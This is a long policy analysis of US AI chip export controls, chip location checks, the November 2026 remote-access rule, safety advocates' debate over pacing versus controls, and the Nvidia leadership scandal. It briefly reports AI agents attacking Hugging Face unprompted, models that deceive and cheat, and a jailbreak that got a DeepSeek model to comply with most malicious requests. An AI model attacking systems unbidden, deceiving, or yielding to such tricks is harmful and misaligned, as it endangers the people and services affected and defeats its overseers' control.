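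Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. A cautious inspector would use that speed, which widens the circle to 1,500 kilometres and still excludes China.

The real network is slower than the formula assumes because cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself add delay. A chip that hasn't been tampered with therefore always looks farther away than it is. This makes a fast reply good proof that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply may only reflect a bad connection.

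How useful that proof is depends on geography. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.5 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds would be consistent with a data centre in Shenzhen. Timing cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates them.

### Cheating, cost and Nvidia

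A smuggler cannot disguise the location of a chip in China by relaying the landmark's messages through an ordinary computer in Malaysia. The computer has no secret key, so it must forward each number to the chip and wait for the answer, which delays the reply further. Extracting the key from the chip would work, because a machine near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place. That takes skill and expensive equipment and has to be repeated for each chip, but a government could consider it worthwhile.

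An easier way to evade the test is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The chip can still train models inside its own cluster, but it no longer responds to the landmark. A chip that doesn't respond might also be broken, in storage or behind a strict company firewall, so someone has to investigate. The test narrows the search for BIS, but the agency still needs inspectors and a penalty for operators who cannot produce the chip. Proposals such as "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new permit, would remove the need for that search, but they would also let whoever issues the permits switch off other people's computers.

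The test also does not detect offshore rental, because a chip in Johor that is training a model for Alibaba is still where its owner declared it to be.

Sending the messages costs almost nothing. Testing a million chips every hour would take about 280 exchanges a second, which a single server could handle. The larger expenses are secure software, a network of landmarks and the staff to follow up on chips that don't respond. Adding new circuits costs more because it means redesigning the chip, though the circuits can be small. Ansari describes a proposal for 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100.

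Nvidia at first opposed building tracking or other controls into chips. In August 2025, its post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." argued that any built-in control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company to ask whether the H20 contained tracking features, so it had a commercial reason to be emphatic. In December, however, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, partly by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

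That change weakened the claim that location checks were impractical, but it did not make them an enforcement tool. Nvidia offered the software to data-centre operators as an optional way to manage their machines, and smugglers have no reason to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia also said it had formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress considered making the checks compulsory. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator and China hawk, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. It did not prescribe the timing method or any other specific technique, but called for techniques that were feasible when the bill became law.

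The bill would also require companies with export licences to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with. It would require the Commerce and Defense departments to study what other security features might be worth adding.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. In a March statement, its president, John Neuffer, said that members wanted to stop diversion but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA 2026). This is a reasonable objection to requiring new circuits within 180 days, but a weaker one to requiring software that uses keys already on the chip, particularly once Nvidia had built such software.

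The bill applied to chips before export, so it would not have helped find chips already smuggled. The inspected share of the world's computing power would have grown only as new chips replaced old ones. In 2026 that would have happened fairly quickly, because each generation of chips is several times as powerful as the last.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Offshore rental was more a legal problem than a detection problem. American export rules cover goods, software and technology that move, and a chip in Malaysia does not move when a Chinese company rents it. BIS had told companies for years that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller did not send the customer any controlled item.

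It then moved away from that position in stages. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, without explaining whether this covered rented chips. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for military or weapons uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. A seller must make enquiries after a red flag, but the red flag does not by itself forbid the sale.

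The Remote Access Security Act would have settled the matter by statute. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and the bill would add remote access, meaning the use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by November. BIS had argued for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed the extra authority.

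In mid-November BIS went ahead without it. Its interim rule, the one that also repealed the AI Diffusion Framework, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo. In H100s or H200s it comes to:

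12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At full speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000, would be more than seven times the limit. According to WilmerHale, the framework let exporters ship more than twice the limit in a small order without a licence.

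The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator in Johor installs chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must warn buyers of this and keep records showing that the data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

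Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also applies when a data centre's customer trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so a seller may have to know who its customer's customers are. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. The only general exception is for systems that rank or recommend products and content but do not generate new content, and the exporter must report them. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could therefore rent chips abroad to choose videos for users' feeds but would need a licence to train a chatbot on the same machines.

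The obvious way around a numerical limit is to split orders, so BIS counts the chips in data centres together if the sites share resources or balance work between them. Suppose a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s at each of twenty unconnected sites, or 14,000 in total. It could not easily train one large model on them, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange results. But it could run copies of a finished model at every site and use the attempted solutions they generate to improve the model later. Whether this complied with the rule would depend on how BIS interprets linked data centres, and enforcement would depend on someone noticing the arrangement.

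The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported. A Chinese company could still rent chips there from an American cloud provider. The omission may be deliberate, since American companies would earn the money and could see what their customers were doing.

The rule's licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries is meant to stop diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). American-owned buyers are exempt only if their suppliers file monthly reports, and these buyers must still follow the rental rule. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under American export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce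 Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The rule also made it harder to order advanced chips from a foreign factory through a front company, and this affected companies in some countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot get the status that would let factories ship their advanced chips without a licence, unless BIS has already approved them.

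Lawyers doubted parts of the rule. BIS claims that its 2023 wording already prohibited much of this rental, and it has invited companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Yet it had told companies that computing services were outside its rules, and had supported a bill to bring them in. A court may have to decide whether the 2018 act already gave BIS the power to regulate this rental. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that doubt if it passed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the rule the largest expansion of advanced-computing controls under Trump and says it leaves important questions open about which existing contracts qualify for the 90 days.

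### Rhodium's scenarios

Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. They estimate that the American total would be six times the Chinese total in 2027 if Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. It would be twelve times the Chinese total if Washington instead enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

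| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, with rental through American clouds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If total American computing power is the same in both scenarios, raising the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from seven to twelve means that Chinese firms have about 40% less in 2027. The difference roughly indicates how much they could get from American clouds and licensed sales. It doesn't measure current smuggling, because Rhodium Group treats closing the illegal routes as necessary for either policy to make sense.

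The size of the gap in 2030 depends mainly on how fast China's own chip factories grow. Enforcement makes an enormous difference if they grow slowly, but if they grow fast, the gap is five times with enforcement and three times with a deal. Opponents of the controls argue that tight limits would make Chinese chipmaking grow fast. If they are right, the fair comparison is between enforcement with fast growth and a deal with slow growth, and the gap is five times in both cases. Rhodium expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, which would make that comparison too generous to the opponents.

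The enforcement scenario also assumes the government does all of these things and keeps doing them. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is more likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. Megaspeed's seventeen months off the Entity List support that view.

Megaspeed's purchases barely affect the gap that hawks want to keep. If all of its roughly 130,000 chips were H100s, they would equal about 33,000 of Nvidia's B300s. That is less than half a percent of the 6.89 million David Feith cited as American output for 2026.

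They matter much more for the number of frontier developers. The same 130,000 chips in one cluster could do 10^26 operations in 18 to 27 days at a third to half of peak speed. Even a twelvefold lead leaves the other side with a twelfth of 6.89 million B300s, or about 570,000, which together could do 10^26 operations in a day or two. Better enforcement would slow Chinese developers and might reduce how many of them can compete, but Rhodium's figures give no reason to think it would stop all of them from competing.

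### Whose chips to track

Hawks and safety advocates can both support location checks on exported chips, but safety advocates often also want to use them to verify an international agreement to limit training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model beyond an agreed number of operations. One co-author is Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The scheme starts with measures familiar to hawks, such as export controls, customer checks, a chip register and confirmation of each chip's location after sale, and adds limits inside the chip to enforce the training threshold.

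Such an agreement would have to cover American chips, because neither China nor the United States would stop training on the other's promise. The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that go abroad, so even a perfect system built under it could track every Nvidia chip in Johor without covering a cluster in Texas. Someone who supports the act in order to beat China has no reason to extend it to chips in the United States, and good reason not to, because foreign inspectors might learn how much computing power American companies have and what they use it for.

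The two uses also need different tools, because an export official mainly needs to know where a chip is, while an inspector checking a limit on training needs to know what the chip has been doing. Ansari sorted 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to working and found that the ones a treaty needs most, including meters that count a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of what it trained, are the least developed. Software has recognised AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training.

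Trust is a harder problem. In export enforcement, the United States designs the chips, holds the keys and runs the landmarks, so it only has to convince itself. In a treaty, China would have to trust Nvidia's keys and America's landmarks, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Ansari argues that inspectors could settle for hardware that shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Each side would also need to examine the design, so some proposals use security components with published designs.

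Work on export tracking could still help verify a treaty, but it could also make one harder to reach. It would produce landmarks, registers and engineers experienced in running them, and it might persuade chipmakers to put better security into every chip they sell, including those that stay in America. However, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20 in July 2025, soon after American lawmakers had called for chips to be tracked. If those officials come to see location checks as a tool for keeping chips out of China, they may not later accept the same checks as a neutral way to verify a shared limit.

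## Keep the controls or trade them for a slowdown: the safety advocates' dispute

Beijing's suspicion of tracked chips is one example of a broader worry some AI safety advocates have about the controls. They accept that fewer chips slow Chinese developers, but they doubt that this makes a catastrophe less likely, because preventing one may take China's help. Other safety advocates think the controls are the best way to get that help, or to manage without it. The dispute became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, a deliberate slowdown in the development of the most capable models, and asking Washington to tighten the controls on China.

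### The case against the controls

The critics worry most about trust, because a joint slowdown would require each government to believe that the other intended to honor it. American officials have said since 2022 that they want as large a lead as possible, so Beijing has reason to read any American proposal to slow down as a plan to keep China in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described the problem in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Washington wants help with frontier safety while it restricts frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

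The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay gave the critics some evidence. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and counted 12 mentions of China, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found the essay contradictory because it asked for both China's cooperation and limits on China's chips.

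State media have an interest in ending the controls, though, and would probably attack any prominent supporter of them. The two governments also kept talking. They planned discussions of frontier AI risks for mid-September, and around Xi Jinping's state visit that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The chip controls had been in force for nearly four years by then, so they did not rule out a modest agreement. But a slowdown, unlike a hotline, would require major sacrifices from both countries.

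The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has impeded work on an international framework for safe AI. That is plausible, but the rivalry would continue without the chip controls, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from them.

Critics also argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. If so, the US would lose the leverage that was supposed to make a treaty possible, and inspectors could no longer count China's computing power from Nvidia's sales records.

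The controls could also affect whether China goes to war over Taiwan, which it claims as its territory and where TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. When Chinese companies could buy those chips freely, a war that destroyed the factories would have hurt AI development in both countries. Now it would hurt American developers far more than Chinese ones. If the Chinese government believed that AI would decide the balance of power and that China was losing, it might be more willing to risk a war. But Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before anyone cared about AI chips, and a war would do China enormous harm unrelated to AI. The controls are probably a small part of their calculation, though they could matter more if American officials keep telling Beijing that the US lead will be permanent.

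The last and simplest objection is that the controls don't slow American companies, which are at the frontier. If the danger lies in the next generation of models, holding back China, which is in second place, doesn't postpone it, and politicians can point to the race as a reason to let American companies hurry. The objection is right on this point, so supporters of the controls need another policy to slow American companies, and for several years they had no serious proposal for one.

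Some safety advocates separate the policy from the rhetoric around it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought an "aggressively adversarial framing" would not lead to good outcomes. A softer tone would be easy to adopt, but Chinese companies would still be short of chips, and Beijing presumably pays more attention to the shortage than to the tone.

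### Leverage, and the world it needs

Supporters of the controls reply that a joint slowdown is very unlikely without pressure. China is behind, and an agreement that froze everyone's position would keep it there. Beijing would have to gain something by signing or lose something by refusing, and control over chips gives Washington a way to arrange either. If no agreement comes, the US lead gives American developers some room to be careful.

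One critic replied, in an online debate among people worried about AI risk, that chip controls would be useful leverage if the United States were trying to force a mutual pause. But he wrote that the Biden administration had no such plan when it imposed the controls, and that the Trump administration was even less interested in a pause. Leverage might still help some later government, but a deal would also need trust, which he thought the controls were eroding.

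The two sides disagree mainly about which future is likely. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sketched a set of scenarios that differ in how much political will exists to deal with misalignment. The last column of the table adds what chip controls could contribute to each.

| Scenario | Who slows down | What chip controls could add |
|---|---|---|
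| Plan A | The major powers, under a strong international agreement that might last about ten years | Something to offer China, and chips that inspectors can count |
| Plan B | American companies, because Washington treats a long lead as a top security priority; safety work gets one to three years | Much of the lead itself |
| Plan C | The leading company, which spends its own lead of a few months without much government help | Little, if its closest rival is also American |
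| Plan D | Nobody, though a few dozen people at most inside the leading company work on the problem | Almost nothing |

The critic in the online debate evidently thought the world was closer to Plan D than to Plan A. If he is right, the controls reduce trust without producing any caution. By the same reasoning, a safety advocate might even have welcomed Trump's decision to sell H200s to China, since it gave up leverage that nobody meant to use and removed a source of hostility.

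The counterargument is that chip sales are very hard to reverse. Washington can lift a control quickly, but it cannot recall chips already running in Chinese data centres. An advocate who thinks there is even a modest chance of Plan A or Plan B in the next few years therefore has a reason to keep the controls until then. The drawback is whatever trust the controls destroy in the meantime, though the September talks suggest that some survived.

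Plan B also explains why safety advocates would work with China hawks. It requires a government that wants a long lead, for whatever reason. It also requires that government to let companies use the time for safety work, which hawks who helped win the lead never agreed to.

### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic's public position was close to the hawks' at first but later changed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in the controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington has done nothing, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

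Most of the paper is about repression, cyber attacks and military power, but it also makes a safety argument. It says that when two countries are close in AI, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers do less about safety. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

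These figures are good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control. That risk does not depend on whether a model refuses to help criminals, and American companies had not solved it either.

The paper also answers the claim that controls drive China to build its own chips. It notes that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not produced enough chips. It cites an analysis that expects Huawei to make just 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The early start shows that Beijing already wanted self-reliance, but the controls may still have made it try harder. The forecast is more persuasive, because if Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, any extra effort hasn't yet closed the gap.

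The company took nearly the opposite view of cooperation from the critics. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It offers no historical example, and the obvious precedent fits this view poorly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. A country far behind may prefer to catch up before it negotiates.

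The paper's three recommendations are to close the chip loopholes, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them calls for American companies to slow down or test more, and a hawk with no interest in misalignment could support all three. The paper says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it does not say what the rules would require of the leading companies.

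### Pacing at home, controls abroad

Four months later, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down, for two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

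Amodei had not always thought a slowdown made sense. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and nobody could say what the extra time was for. By 2026 researchers could study systems that deceived and cheated. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable and used it well.

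His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law got in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

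Amodei did not want to stop training, and he said companies could pace themselves without giving up the American lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent distillation, and noted that his call for a lead "as large as possible" echoed the Biden administration. The Global Times quoted his prediction that these measures would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", and the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed that report in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

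Amodei acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). His argument therefore implies that each month of caution shortens the lead, and each month by which the controls set China back lengthens it. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and applauded the new hotline. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. He also wanted regulators to block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, an approach he preferred to caps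 on compute. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wanted such rules combined with chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

Anthropic had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei called this a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

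Mowshowitz supported most of this but thought Amodei was too cautious about China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that the United States had a bigger lead than Amodei allowed, particularly if the question is whether China could advance the frontier by itself after reaching it. He also noted that Amodei had not said whether he would want a pause if China joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply to a joint pause, so perhaps he would not want one. Safety advocates who do want one would value the controls mainly as a means to it, while Amodei values them even if no such agreement is ever reached.

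### How many months a slowdown would cost

An article in ChinaTalk tries to estimate what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The true gap is probably wider, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the article adds two months.

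IFP estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put America about 13 months ahead, but IFP estimates that distillation lets China make up about six and a half of those months.

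The author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader uses less energy. Chinese companies also buy training material a few months after American companies paid a premium for it, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. The author therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than IFP's figure.

The evidence for that figure is thin. Part of it comes from the distillation experiments DeepSeek reported with its R1 model, and American companies have since made copying their models harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. But a coding assistant has to show the customer the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a Chinese company can still train on those. Coding is also the skill that matters most for AI that builds better AI.

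If Chinese companies depend this much on following American ones, slowing the American companies would slow them too. For example, if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might barely change. The author concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

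This fits badly with part of Amodei's programme. Stopping distillation would widen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

The cost of using less compute is easier to calculate. Suppose the compute that developers use for their largest training runs grows fivefold a year. A company that suddenly has half as much as it planned is back where it expected to be some months earlier:

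months lost = 12 × log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly growth)

12 × log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5.2 months

Giving up half the chips therefore means losing about five months, and giving up three quarters means losing about ten. The loss is small because compute grows quickly.

The calculation leaves out better software. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to another 2.8-fold growth a year. Together the two trends make fourteenfold growth a year. At that rate, halving the chips causes a delay of only about three months. IFP's numbers imply almost the same delay, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is three and a quarter months per doubling.

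The table extends IFP's estimate to other ratios to show how pacing and chip controls offset each other. Only the second row is IFP's own estimate. The final column assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead.

| American compute as a multiple of China's | How it could come about | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | China's compute halves | 16 months | 8 months |
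| 16 | As now, or both countries halve | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | American labs halve theirs alone | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 | American labs cut theirs to a quarter alone | 6.5 months | 3 months |

On these figures, American labs could halve their compute without losing any of their lead if better enforcement also halved China's. This example quantifies Amodei's position. By the same rule, Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2027, in which America has either seven or twelve times China's compute, differ by about two and a half months of American lead before accounting for distillation and just over one month after.

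The losses from pacing could be larger than this. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so halving a company's compute would slow its software progress too. AI systems that speed up research would also increase the progress made each month, so a five-month gap in 2028 could be a much larger difference in ability than the same gap today.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes a single cut, after which growth resumes. Under a cap, the leader's compute stays flat while its followers' compute keeps growing. If American labs froze their compute and China's went on growing fivefold a year from a sixteenth of the American level, China would catch up in about 21 months. If the controls held China's growth to a doubling every year, catching up would take four years. How long America could keep a cap without losing its lead therefore depends mostly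 on how well the controls work.

The size of the lead also limits how far America can slow down alone. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but by his own account the lead is 6 to 12 months. American companies cannot slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless China slows down as well, either because it has less to copy or because it has agreed to. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper would be enough, but Anthropic hopes for that lead in 2028, and only if Washington does everything the company asks.

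### Trading the controls for a deal

Another proposal would use the controls to get China to agree to a slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will never sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

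Amodei proposes keeping the controls and asking for cooperation as well, which Lee found hard to imagine. Trading the controls for a slowdown answers her question by offering China relief. But it also means accepting that the American lead may one day end, since they expect Beijing to refuse a deal that would preserve it permanently.

The threat works only if Beijing believes it. In the year before the proposal, Washington had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for China. It had also left Megaspeed off its blacklist for more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have expected the restrictions to loosen without any concession from China.

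A trade would also work only if Beijing wants the chips. Chinese companies clearly do, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". But Chinese officials discouraged those companies from buying H200s, so Beijing is unlikely to concede much for more chips of that kind. An offer of Nvidia's newest generation would be worth more to Beijing but much harder for Washington to make.

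China also has leverage. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and in 2025 it promised to keep exporting them in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. An American threat to throttle could provoke a Chinese one, and the negotiations might then cover rare earths and tariffs but not safety.

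Another problem with the trade is that China could end a slowdown at any time and keep the chips it had already received. Washington could instead offer to rent out chips in American data centres, or in data centres that American companies run abroad. It could then cut off access if China broke the agreement, and the cloud companies could see how much computing their customers were doing. Offshore rental, which BIS moved to restrict in November 2026, might therefore be a better concession than sales. But Beijing might refuse to depend on a service that its rival can turn off.

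*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column on the conservative American site Townhall, recounts a conversation that shows how differently the two countries may see such bargains. The columnist reminded a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Someone who associates arms control with the Soviet collapse will want more than a promise of stability.

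### What the lead is for

Most of the hawkish reaction to pacing was about the slowdown, since hawks did not object to Amodei's chip policy. Trump called the demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a comment piece on the British site UnHerd. NDTV noted that Trump and Amodei agreed on the need to keep China from catching up, even as Trump attacked Amodei.

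Someone who took ChinaTalk's estimates seriously could reply to Leavy that the US would lose a few months at most in a modest slowdown, and that China would lose some of those months too. That reply would persuade only someone who thinks a smaller lead might be enough. Sullivan's formula, which Amodei himself borrowed, treats no lead as large enough, and any month spent on testing makes the lead smaller than it could have been.

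Not everyone on the right rejected a bargain. The Townhall column appeared in May, as Trump met Xi in Beijing, and reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named "runaway AI" as one of two risks that needed the leaders' attention. But its title said that Trump held the cards, and a president who believes that has little reason to offer China a way out of second place.

The safety advocates in this dispute all want to use or trade the American lead over China. If tighter controls added three months to that lead, a hawk would try to keep all three. Amodei would let American companies use some of that time to make their models safer. Goldstein and Salib would be willing to give up the three months if China slowed down too. The hawks and the safety advocates could all support the same bill to tighten the controls, because none of these plans works if the chips have already gone to China.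 They would disagree over a proposal to hold back an American company or let China catch up.

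## The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill, November to December 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Congress was considering three bills to tighten the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit chip sales to China, the MATCH Act would limit sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. Their sponsors wanted to attach all three to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Nvidia had defeated a similar attempt in 2025 and might well have done so again if its chief executive's private life had not become a national security story.

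### The Huang affair

On 29 October, according to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two are not related. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases of Nvidia chips American investigators were already examining.

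On 8 November Jensen Huang told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. Three days later the Times reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked under him, and on 12 November he resigned. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

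The affair, the resignation and Trump's intervention are well established, but the claim that Alice Huang worked for Beijing is not, and the Chinese government denies it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy and that the FBI was investigating, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026). Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, and the authorities barred her from returning. But the police were investigating commercial offences, and they found too little evidence to connect her to suspected false declarations about servers. CNN reported that people familiar with the American evidence disagreed about its strength, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*.

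Nobody has shown that the relationship changed Nvidia's position on selling to China either. Nvidia clearly stood to profit from those sales, which is enough to explain Huang's lobbying.

Some hawks in the administration saw the intelligence as a way to win the argument over chips. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw a classified memo about it in March. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* reports that one person told the Washington Post that Rubio had put the CIA's findings more assertively than the agency had. A former official who worked on chip policy said that members of Trump's national security team "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president". Even if they had that motive, they may have been right about Alice Huang.

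### Hearings and an election

The leaders of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December and questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

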